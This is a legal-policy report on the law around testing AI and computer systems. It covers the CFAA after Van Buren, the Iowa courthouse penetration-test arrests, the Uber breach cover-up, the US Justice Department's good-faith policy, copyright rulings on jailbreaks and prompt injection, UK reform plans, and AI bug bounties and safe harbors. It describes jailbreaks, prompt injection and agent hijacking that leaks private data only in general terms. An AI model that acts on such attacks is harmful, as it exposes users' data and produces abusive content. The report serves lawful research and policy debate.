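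The other three justices would have asked whether Van Buren was entitled to the information in the circumstances. They pointed out that property law generally protects owners against misuse as well as unlawful entry. Under their approach, a tester's purpose would matter a great deal, but so would every restriction a company put in writing.

The majority worried about that. They wrote that if breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, it would also be a crime to read the news on a work computer, embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook. The government had replied that other words in the statute might limit its power to prosecute, and that it had historically charged only more serious conduct like Van Buren's. The majority was not reassured, partly because the government, in its charging policy at the time, told prosecutors only that a charge for breaking a website's terms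 "may not be warranted".

That passage suggests that a company's terms of use are not a gate. But in a footnote, the justices declined to say whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can too. A Lawfare commentary firmly argues that violating terms of service is not a CFAA crime, though it acknowledges that the footnote leaves open what a closed gate is. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, written by someone who uses such research methods, is more cautious. It describes lingering uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters, but expects a narrow reading of the gate metaphor.

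Suppose someone with an ordinary account gets a shop's chatbot to write a racist joke by pretending to be a novelist, and the shop's terms forbid this. The login is valid and the shop invites the public to use the chatbot, so it is hard to find a gate that was down. The model's training to refuse is a poor candidate, because the model composed the joke on request rather than retrieving it from a closed folder.

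If the same user talked the chatbot into displaying another customer's order, a prosecutor would have a much better argument. The user would still only have typed, but the information would come from a part of the system that is off limits to them. The case of someone who opens a second account after the shop has banned the first falls somewhere in between. These are guesses about how judges would extend a ruling on a police database.

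A prosecutor might also cite Morris. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and argued that he had merely exceeded the access he already had. The judges disagreed, partly because he had exploited a mail program and a program for looking up other users without using either "in any way related to their intended function". One could say much the same of a jailbreak. However, Morris used those programs to get into machines where he had no account, whereas a jailbreaker normally stays inside the conversation.

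The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is poorly suited to a company that was only embarrassed. People who sue under it have to show damage or loss, and the Supreme Court has read those words as focusing on technological harm, such as corrupted files. The company can still close the user's account.

### Permission from the wrong office

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn went to jail despite having a written contract. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to test the security of the state's courts, including some of the buildings. The rules of engagement listed the Dallas County Courthouse. State officials gave the two men a letter to show any police officer who stopped them, and asked that local police get no advance warning.

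On the night of September 10 the pair found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it so that it locked, then reopened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the gap. The alarm went off and they waited for the police. The fullest account of what followed is their own side's court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies heavily on body-camera video. According to the filing, a sergeant phoned a state official who had signed the letter, the official confirmed the job, and a deputy told the men they could leave. About two minutes later the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He told them the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and within about a minute he had decided to jail them.

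Leonard had a point about the building. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a neutral summary of a hearing on the arrests, notes that the courthouse houses county offices unrelated to the courts and that the sheriff's office provides its security. Court officials told Coalfire in 2015 that they didn't control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract, and the courts' legal staff never reviewed it.

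The scope was also in dispute. The testers said in a filing that the rules allowed physical attacks between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Court officials told the senators that tests outside business hours needed their approval, that they knew of no request for it, and that they had expected the testers to use lockpicks only in secured areas that the officials controlled. The contract also barred the men from forcing doors open, and Leonard thought using the cutting board broke that rule.

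The courts hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found the contract ambiguous and saw no ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The firm said the state courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it couldn't say whether that authority extended to the rest of the building.

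The two men first faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate who didn't know the state had hired them raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each, and later said she would have considered releasing them without bail. The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. By then the state's supreme court had banned testers from physically breaking into courthouses or entering them after hours.

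DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff and settled for $600,000 in January 2026. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), their lawyer, Martin Diaz, blamed a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's judicial branch. The two testers wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirmed that their work was authorized. But the lawsuit ended without a verdict, and neither the settlement nor the dropped charges resolved whether state officials could let someone break into a county building.

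Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, admitted that the firm hadn't known who owned what. In KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), he said that testers typically treat a list of network addresses from a client's security chief as enough permission to test them. This assumption is at least as risky with AI products, which companies often assemble from one another's parts. A shop can permit an attack on its own chatbot, but the model may run on the developer's servers and a third company may hold the customer records. A tester with only the shop's permission should find out who runs the other systems.

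The secrecy also meant that deputies answered a burglar alarm without knowing it was an exercise, and state senators complained that somebody could have been hurt. A confidential call to the sheriff would have made the test slightly less realistic but would probably have prevented the arrests. McAndrew said Coalfire would likely insist on telling law enforcement before future tests of public bodies.

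### Permission after the theft

In 2016 two hackers broke into data that Uber stored with Amazon. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, paid them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he justified the payment by calling it a bug bounty. After an earlier breach in 2014, Uber had a duty to report such incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but Sullivan didn't report this one.

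In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation of Uber's security and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a known felony. If Uber had given the hackers permission, there was arguably no felony to conceal, so Sullivan's lawyers had good reason to claim that it had. At the appeal hearing, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*, one of his lawyers cited a company lawyer's testimony that once Uber makes a payment, it is authorized.

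The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). It issued the opinion in March and amended it in November, when it also denied a request for a rehearing by a larger panel. The judges found that calling the hack a bug bounty and having the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements didn't erase any illegality, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025).

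That result fits how other judges have read the CFAA. In Auernheimer's case, the Third Circuit noted that the offense of obtaining information without authorization is complete even if the intruder immediately destroys the information without looking at it. If the crime is complete by then, it's hard to see how a later payment could undo it. The people whose data the hackers took hadn't signed anything either.

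Sullivan faced up to eight years in prison. He received probation and 200 hours of community service, according to law firm Baker Botts' summary of the case, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan* (2025).

This ruling shouldn't put ordinary bug bounties at risk, since the company publishes its rules first and the tester follows them. It matters more for someone who breaks in and asks permission afterwards. Yahoo paid Mangham as a kind of thanks, and a grateful company may never call the police. But on the Ninth Circuit's view, a company's later thanks wouldn't make an unlawful entry lawful.

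### Who ends up in court

Convictions can't show how risky it is to test a system without permission, because court records don't record how many people did roughly what Auernheimer did and were never charged. When a company thanks a hacker, ignores the report or quietly closes an account, the matter usually doesn't reach court. Mangham's dealings with Yahoo appear in a judgment only because he later attacked Facebook. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

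Legal outcomes are also a poor guide to right and wrong. Van Buren sold access to a police database. The justices agreed that this plainly broke his department's rules, but it wasn't a crime under the CFAA. DeMercurio and Wynn did what their client's letter described and spent most of a day in jail. A troll who makes a chatbot mock a bereaved family and then sends them the results may not break any computer intrusion law, though harassment laws might apply.

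None of these cases concerned a person who merely prompted an AI model. Auernheimer's case comes closest, because he and Spitler sent a public server requests that its owner hadn't expected and kept the responses. The appeals judges freed him without deciding whether doing so was a crime.

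## What prosecutors and legislatures now promise good-faith testers

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said the department had never been interested in prosecuting such research, but its charging policy had not ruled out doing so before. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* also defines good faith, with conditions on a tester's purpose, methods and use of the findings.

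The definition fits people looking for software vulnerabilities, but it fits many tests of AI models poorly. Suppose a tester suspects that the chatbot on an apartment rental website steers people with Black-sounding names towards cheaper neighborhoods. The tester opens 100 pairs of accounts that differ only in the name, although the website's terms forbid false names, then asks the same questions from each account and compares the recommendations.

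### The definition, applied to a rental chatbot

The tester must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The rental tester probably fails this requirement, because a chatbot that steers tenants by race does real harm, but no intruder gains from it and no safeguard has failed. Getting the chatbot to reveal other applicants' incomes would count as finding a security flaw. Jailbreaking it into writing slurs is arguable, because the tester bypasses a refusal, which is a kind of safeguard. A biased answer to an ordinary question is much harder to classify as a security flaw.

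The word "solely" also appears to be a problem for testers with mixed motives. An academic who wants a publication can probably still qualify, because the word applies to the reason for accessing the computer, and the academic publishes the results later. A person who attacked the chatbot partly for fun has a weaker case. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) interprets the policy as covering both conduct and intent, so careful methods alone don't satisfy it.

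The tester must also work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". "Designed" refers to the plan, so an unforeseeable accident shouldn't disqualify a careful tester. The rental tester would have to stop before booking viewings, because fake bookings could take slots from real tenants. Auernheimer would have struggled to meet this condition, since he kept collecting email addresses after a handful had proved the flaw. Read literally, "any harm" is stricter than proportionality. The pharmacy test knowingly took up some of the pharmacists' time, and the definition includes no step for prosecutors to weigh that harm against the benefit.

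The findings must serve "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of services or of the people who use them. A tester who reports to the website and publishes later easily meets this condition, while one who posts only the ugliest reply to gain followers probably doesn't. "Safety" is broader than "security", and the rental tester could argue that discrimination makes renters less safe. But the word appears only in the part about using the findings, so it doesn't widen the purposes for which a person may access a service.

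A tester who attempts extortion cannot claim good faith. The full announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2022) reposted under the department's title, gives the example of someone who finds vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners and calls it research. Emailing the rental company to ask for $5,000 to keep quiet would count as extortion. A polite request for a fee is a less clear case. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* advises security firms to review how they ask for payment when the company has no bounty program.

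It may not matter much that the rental tester doesn't meet the definition, because another part of the policy covers the same conduct. Under that part, creating fictional accounts on "hiring, housing, or rental websites" is not enough for federal charges, and neither is breaking a restriction in a website's terms of service. Jones Day notes one exception, for contracts or policies that entirely bar a person from particular files, databases, folders or accounts. A term such as "do not jailbreak our chatbot" restricts how people talk to the chatbot, so it doesn't seem to fall under the exception.

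The exclusion matters when a bias tester accesses data that is off limits. The rental tester, for example, might find a way to open other applicants' files and read a few to compare the scores the system gave them. A security researcher who opened the same files to demonstrate the security flaw could ask for the exemption. The bias tester wanted the scores, so the access wasn't solely about a security flaw. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had made purpose largely irrelevant to whether such access is a crime, but a year later the department made it relevant again to charging decisions.

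### Who can ignore the policy

Every federal prosecutor has to follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before bringing CFAA charges. If the section recommends against charging, the prosecutor must inform the deputy attorney general and in some cases get approval. A single zealous prosecutor would therefore find it hard to charge a researcher.

The Justice Department's promise doesn't bind anyone else. Legal experts warned in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) that defendants can't use the policy as a defense in court and that it doesn't protect them from civil suits. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* points out that the CFAA carries civil as well as criminal penalties. The rental company could therefore still sue, although it would have to show damage or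 loss. States also have their own computer crime laws, like the New Jersey one that prosecutors used against Auernheimer, and state prosecutors don't answer to the Justice Department.

A later administration can also rewrite the policy without Congress, as happened when the 2022 version replaced one from 2014. The department has archived its 2022 announcement under a notice that the information may be outdated. The binding text is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for prosecutors, so archiving the announcement didn't repeal the policy. Anyone planning to rely on the 2022 policy should read the current manual first.

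### What the Copyright Office refused and what it clarified

Testers of AI models face a second federal law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technological controls on access to software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have protection.

In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers petitioned for an exemption for research into AI trustworthiness, including tests for discrimination, toxic output and inaccuracy. Academics supported them, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for legal protection for AI research. The Librarian of Congress acknowledged the benefits of red teaming but denied the petition.

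The reason for the refusal was good for testers. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, explain that the Copyright Office didn't think section 1201 applied to several common techniques in the first place. The office doesn't consider it circumvention to use a jailbreak prompt, open a new account after a ban, get around limits on how fast a user can send requests, or use prompt injection, which means slipping an AI system instructions that override its own. A company that threatens a jailbreaker with a section 1201 lawsuit is therefore contradicting the Copyright Office's interpretation.

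A clarification is weaker than an exemption. It covers those techniques when a tester uses them on their own, and it doesn't resolve any questions under the CFAA, including the status of a banned user who returns under a new name. Geiger and Chopra say that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for research that isn't about security. So if two people break the same encryption, one to look for a security hole and the other to look for racial bias, only the first has a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to punish testers who keep to stated conditions. Companies' reporting policies generally leave out bias and toxicity too. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

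### Britain's 300 accredited testers

The UK's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defense for researchers acting in the public interest. Campaigners have pressed for reform since 2020. According to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments in January 2025, saying criminals could exploit them as a loophole. By December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was promising a defense, and in May 2026 the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill.

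In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans said the defense would cover only scanning, which means probing internet-facing systems from outside. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals and hold an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold one, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

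The government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give malicious hackers legal cover. In February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told a committee of MPs that the government was developing a "limited defence" with strong safeguards against misuse (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The worry has some basis, since Mangham also called himself an ethical hacker. A probation officer, a psychologist and a judge had to assess his claim, whereas a court can check an accreditation quickly.

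Critics reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have less restrictive rules and none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. Commercial services based abroad already scan British systems continuously, so the defense would protect an activity that hardly needs it. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that tying the defense to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

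The requirement to stop at once is the weakest part of the plan. Owners of conventional systems routinely want proof that a flaw is real before they act, and proof matters even more with a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. A tester who has to stop at the first alarming answer can't tell a fluke from a flaw that affects one customer in twenty. A limit on the number of attempts, like the 60 conversations in the pharmacy plan, would restrain the tester and still allow a usable finding. The proposals also don't address whether a test run by an AI agent counts as conducted personally by the researcher.

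The opposition had put a different definition to the same committee. It described ethical vulnerability research as access, "whether authorised or otherwise", intended to find weaknesses in a system, provided that the researcher kept the findings secure and shared them only with the people responsible for it. That could include an amateur, but not somebody who published a flaw after the owner ignored it. The opposition asked only for a review of the idea, and the committee didn't adopt it. Narayan, the minister, said "I would not wish to define it technically" when an MP asked what ethical vulnerability research was.

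In late June 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming. Until Parliament passes a defense, British testers depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. When one researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network, the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. American researchers received a similar assurance in writing.

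Portugal bases protection on conduct rather than credentials, so hobbyists can qualify. A decree-law of December 2025 exempts people from punishment for some unauthorized access if they act only to find vulnerabilities and improve security, do no more than that requires, seek no gain beyond normal professional pay and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority. It rules out methods such as phishing and knocking a service offline, even for chartered professionals. Prosecutors have more to examine than they would under the British plan, but most of it is behavior that leaves records. The law is still about vulnerabilities, so it would probably do little for the rental tester.

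### Ten state bills and one useful definition

US states have been writing their own AI laws, mostly aimed at the largest developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require developers to publish safety frameworks, plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

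The review mainly concerns people who use an AI model to test another system. A Michigan bill lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that developers must plan for, and makes no exception for attacks the system's owner agreed to. That duty gives developers another reason to have their models refuse to help professional testers, even those with a signed contract. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and concedes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The Michigan bill also covers only disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary test would cause.

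Connecticut's law handles permission better. As Disclose.io points out, it counts access to a computer as a cyberattack only if the person had no permission or went beyond it, and the access also corrupted data or a system or made them harder to use. A test that the owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer doesn't have to plan against it. The developer can still refuse to help the tester or close the account, because the law doesn't forbid treating an approved test as misuse. The definition also depends only on permission and damage, so it would cover an unauthorized tester who crashed a server while acting in good faith. It apparently wouldn't cover a thief who copied customer records without altering anything.

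### Tests that need the government's permission

Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may create that material if the safeguards fail. Making or possessing such images is a crime in the UK even when they are entirely AI-generated, and the law firm CMS (2025) says the offense applies "regardless of intent". The Internet Watch Foundation is a charity that works to find and remove such images. Its *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warned that testers, including developers checking their own safeguards, could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image.

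There are good reasons for the law to be this strict. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders' AI images often show real children, including existing victims of abuse. A new image of such a child harms the child whatever its maker intended, and a general exception for testing would encourage offenders to describe their collections as research.

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create defenses, by regulation, for people it has authorized to test whether a technology can produce illegal material. The regulations can attach conditions and fees, allow an authorization to be suspended or withdrawn, and make it a crime to breach the conditions. When it announced the plan in November 2025, the government said it would designate AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.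 Lord Hanson, a minister, told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the scheme also extends to extreme pornography and intimate images of people who haven't consented.

The power to make these regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, two months after the act became law. Before anyone is authorized, ministers have to write the regulations, Parliament has to approve them in draft, and the government has to approve the testers. Until then, a company or volunteer who generates such an image to prove a point can't rely on the new defense.

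The act gives purpose slightly more weight in a related offense of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison. That offense was not yet in force in August 2026. Defendants will have a defense if they can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An independent tester might try to use this defense, but would run a serious risk that a court would read it too narrowly to cover their work.

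A short list of approved testers makes more sense for testing whether image models can produce abuse images than it does for scanning. Few people need to run these tests, and a successful one can produce an image that is itself illegal and harmful, while a scan that finds a vulnerability has usually hurt nobody. A company can invite the public to jailbreak its image model, but it can't exempt anyone from the criminal law on abuse images.

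## What companies permit in bug bounties, safe harbors and terms of service

A company that wants strangers to attack its systems can publish its own permission without waiting for a legislature, and it usually does so through a bug bounty. Large AI developers run bounties too, but they have been much more willing to permit attacks on the software around a model than on the model itself.

### How a bounty turns a break-in into permitted work

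Bounty rules normally start with a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw they may look for. Rules of conduct limit the methods, for example by banning phishing. In a safe harbor clause, the company promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Rewards depend on the severity of the flaw. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, offered from $250 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for a critical one.

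The safe harbor clause matters most legally, because a company that authorizes access in advance removes the basis for a CFAA charge. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, describes research that follows its bounty policy as "'authorized' conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act". It also promises not to sue or call the police over accidental or good-faith breaches of the policy, and it waives conflicting site rules for that research only. A person who found a way into GitHub's servers would ordinarily be an intruder, as Mangham was at Facebook, but GitHub has already agreed to the entry if the servers are in scope and the person follows the rules. Uber, by contrast, tried to give permission after a theft.

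GitHub can make this promise only for itself. If a tester's work touches another company's systems, GitHub warns that it "cannot bind that third party", which may sue or go to the police. Before passing on even anonymous details of a report, GitHub tries to reduce this risk by asking the affected company for a written promise not to pursue the tester.

With AI products, it can be hard to tell who the third parties are. Until May, Anthropic's disclosure policy excluded any system a contractor operated, even one with an Anthropic web address (Anthropic, 2026). A tester who checked only the address could have gone out of scope without noticing.

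GitHub keeps the sole right to decide whether a breach of its policy was accidental or in good faith, and it advises testers to ask first if in doubt. The company therefore judges disputes about its own product, at least until someone goes to court.

Permission and payment don't have to go together. In 2024 OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on its models' behavior that followed its policy, but paid for very little of it. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails, and the program takes reports about many companies' models. However, 0DIN can't give testers permission to look for jailbreaks in another developer's model.

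### The 2024 proposal for an AI safe harbor

The debate about extending these protections to AI began in earnest in March 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues), which compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had bug bounties and even safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. These companies' usage policies forbade jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech, and did not make clear when research was an exception.

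Meta and Anthropic kept the final say on whether a tester had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the authors found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the authors still found its limits unclear.

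Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive any conflicting terms of use and not sue. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend the researcher's account. The second promise is necessary because a company watching for misuse may suspend a researcher it would never sue, since a researcher's request for bomb instructions looks the same as a criminal's. Losing access also matters more with a chatbot than with a search engine, which anyone can study without an account.

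In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They couldn't disrupt the service, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. If they came across another person's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. The pharmacy tester could probably meet all these conditions, while Auernheimer, who passed strangers' email addresses to a reporter, would have broken several.

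### Researchers who lost their accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Of these companies, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. Longpre's team withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't judge whether they had kept to reasonable limits.

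The paper describes one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, had helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney's terms warned users that if they deliberately infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This is Southen's side of the story, but it is specific and not anonymous.

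The paper can't show how common such suspensions were. The authors described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so many people who broke its terms presumably kept their accounts. Other researchers avoided the risk by downloading an open model such as Meta's Llama 2 and attacking it on their own machines. The authors also reported, from informal conversations with colleagues, that testers had an incentive to choose tamer subjects, such as text instead of images. Those conversations didn't include anyone who had already given up such research because of the terms.

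### A standard clause, and who has adopted it

HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a standard clause in January called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The clause applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

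The clause covers more than the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which is limited to security flaws. According to HackerOne's guide for its customers, the clause also covers unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards, even if the work isn't traditional security research. The tester who compared a rental chatbot's answers to people with different names would have a decent claim to protection if the rental website had adopted the clause and put the chatbot in scope. HackerOne also tells companies they shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

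The clause has two weaknesses. A company can adopt it and display the badge while leaving its model out of the program's scope. HackerOne's announcement also doesn't mention account suspensions, the problem that the technical safe harbor was meant to solve. An exemption from the terms of service might help a suspended tester appeal, but it is weaker than a promise to keep the account open.

HackerOne's announcement didn't name any companies that had adopted its AI clause. Companies have to turn that clause on themselves, whereas the older one for ordinary software is on by default in new programs. Even the older clause isn't universal. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy leaves the fields for both clauses blank, and Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, uses its own safe harbor clause instead.

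### What AI companies will pay for

The broadest survey of company policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), examined 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and that only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others.

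Companies accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports about it. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) accepted those. The numbers are small because most companies hadn't addressed the question. The survey also left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as the pharmacy chain.

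Companies exclude jailbreaks from bug bounties for mostly practical reasons. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI noted that some problems can't be fixed directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay, since a bounty buys information that leads to a repair. But a company can promise not to sue a tester whether or not it can fix what the tester finds, so they are poor reasons to withhold a safe harbor.

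OpenAI (2026) has since started paying for reports of some model misbehavior. In March it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, particularly those involving agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent and make it leak private information, and the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program, giving the example of one that only makes a model use rude language, so the person who coaxed a chatbot into praising a massacre would probably earn nothing.

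Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty. Under the May 2026 rules, it pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people who find a jailbreak to email it instead. That request doesn't quite give people permission to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's safe harbor protects people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to research vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy, so someone who jailbreaks the model and then emails the company can't be sure of qualifying.

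Both companies give much clearer permission to testers they have selected. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the current model under a special name. They may use this access only for authorized attacks, and they sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI runs a similar biology bounty, which also requires a nondisclosure agreement. Its applicants are asked for their name, affiliation and experience.

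The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compiled a good comparison for Google and Meta in July 2025, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*. xAI shares a bounty program with the social network X. The program's March 2025 rules direct "model issues" to a safety email address and contain no safe harbor clause. Under xAI's own notice, people take part at their own risk.

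| Developer | Model misbehavior in the public bounty | Jailbreaks | Source and date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: hijacked agents and harmful actions by agents | Only in private campaigns, by application | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | No: infrastructure and code only | By email, or in a separate program by application | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Google | Partly: prompt attacks, manipulated models and extraction of training data | Excluded | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 |
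| Meta | Only privacy or security issues, such as extraction of training data | Not covered | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 |
| xAI | No | By email to the safety team | X, March 2025 |

### Everyone else's terms of service

A tester outside these programs has only the ordinary terms of service to go by. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails or getting around a ban. The paper concluded that the terms prohibit even independent researchers from testing guardrails.

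Other terms are harder to interpret. OpenAI prohibited national security uses without its review and approval, but the authors found no link for requesting approval. Anthropic prohibited products that use deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions. Psychologists often deceive participants in experiments, and they can't easily tell whether the prohibition applies to them. Google spread its terms over several documents, so users had to work out which ones applied.

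Davidson and colleagues want companies to add a standard "Research Use" section to their terms that expressly permits genuine research, including on sensitive topics, if the researchers have appropriate ethical oversight. University researchers could often show this, but amateurs would struggle to because they lack an ethics board. Davidson's team acknowledges that it still needs to interview the researchers affected. The study shows what a cautious reader of the terms would avoid, which may be much more than the companies would punish.

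### Who chooses the examiners

Critics object that a developer with an application program picks its own examiners. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accuse companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and chooses who does the work it commissions, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

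Companies can also keep the results secret. Testers in Anthropic's jailbreak program may say they took part, but they need consent to publish any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has resolved it. There is good reason for secrecy while a method of extracting biological weapons information still works, and perhaps for some time afterwards, since the method may work on a competitor's model. But the rule has no time limit, so Anthropic could also use it to hide an embarrassing failure indefinitely. Testers who think customers should know how often the safeguards fail therefore have a strong reason not to join, though those who mainly want the flaw fixed may not mind.

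The main argument against opening these programs to everyone is that people misusing AI would call themselves researchers. If a developer promised never to suspend a researcher, somebody caught extracting instructions for a nerve agent would have a ready excuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the tester's conduct, which a court or reviewer could later check against the published rules. A criminal who never reported the flaw, or who used the instructions, would lose that protection. This differs from excusing a troll who first mentions testing after a backlash, because the company would have set the conditions beforehand.

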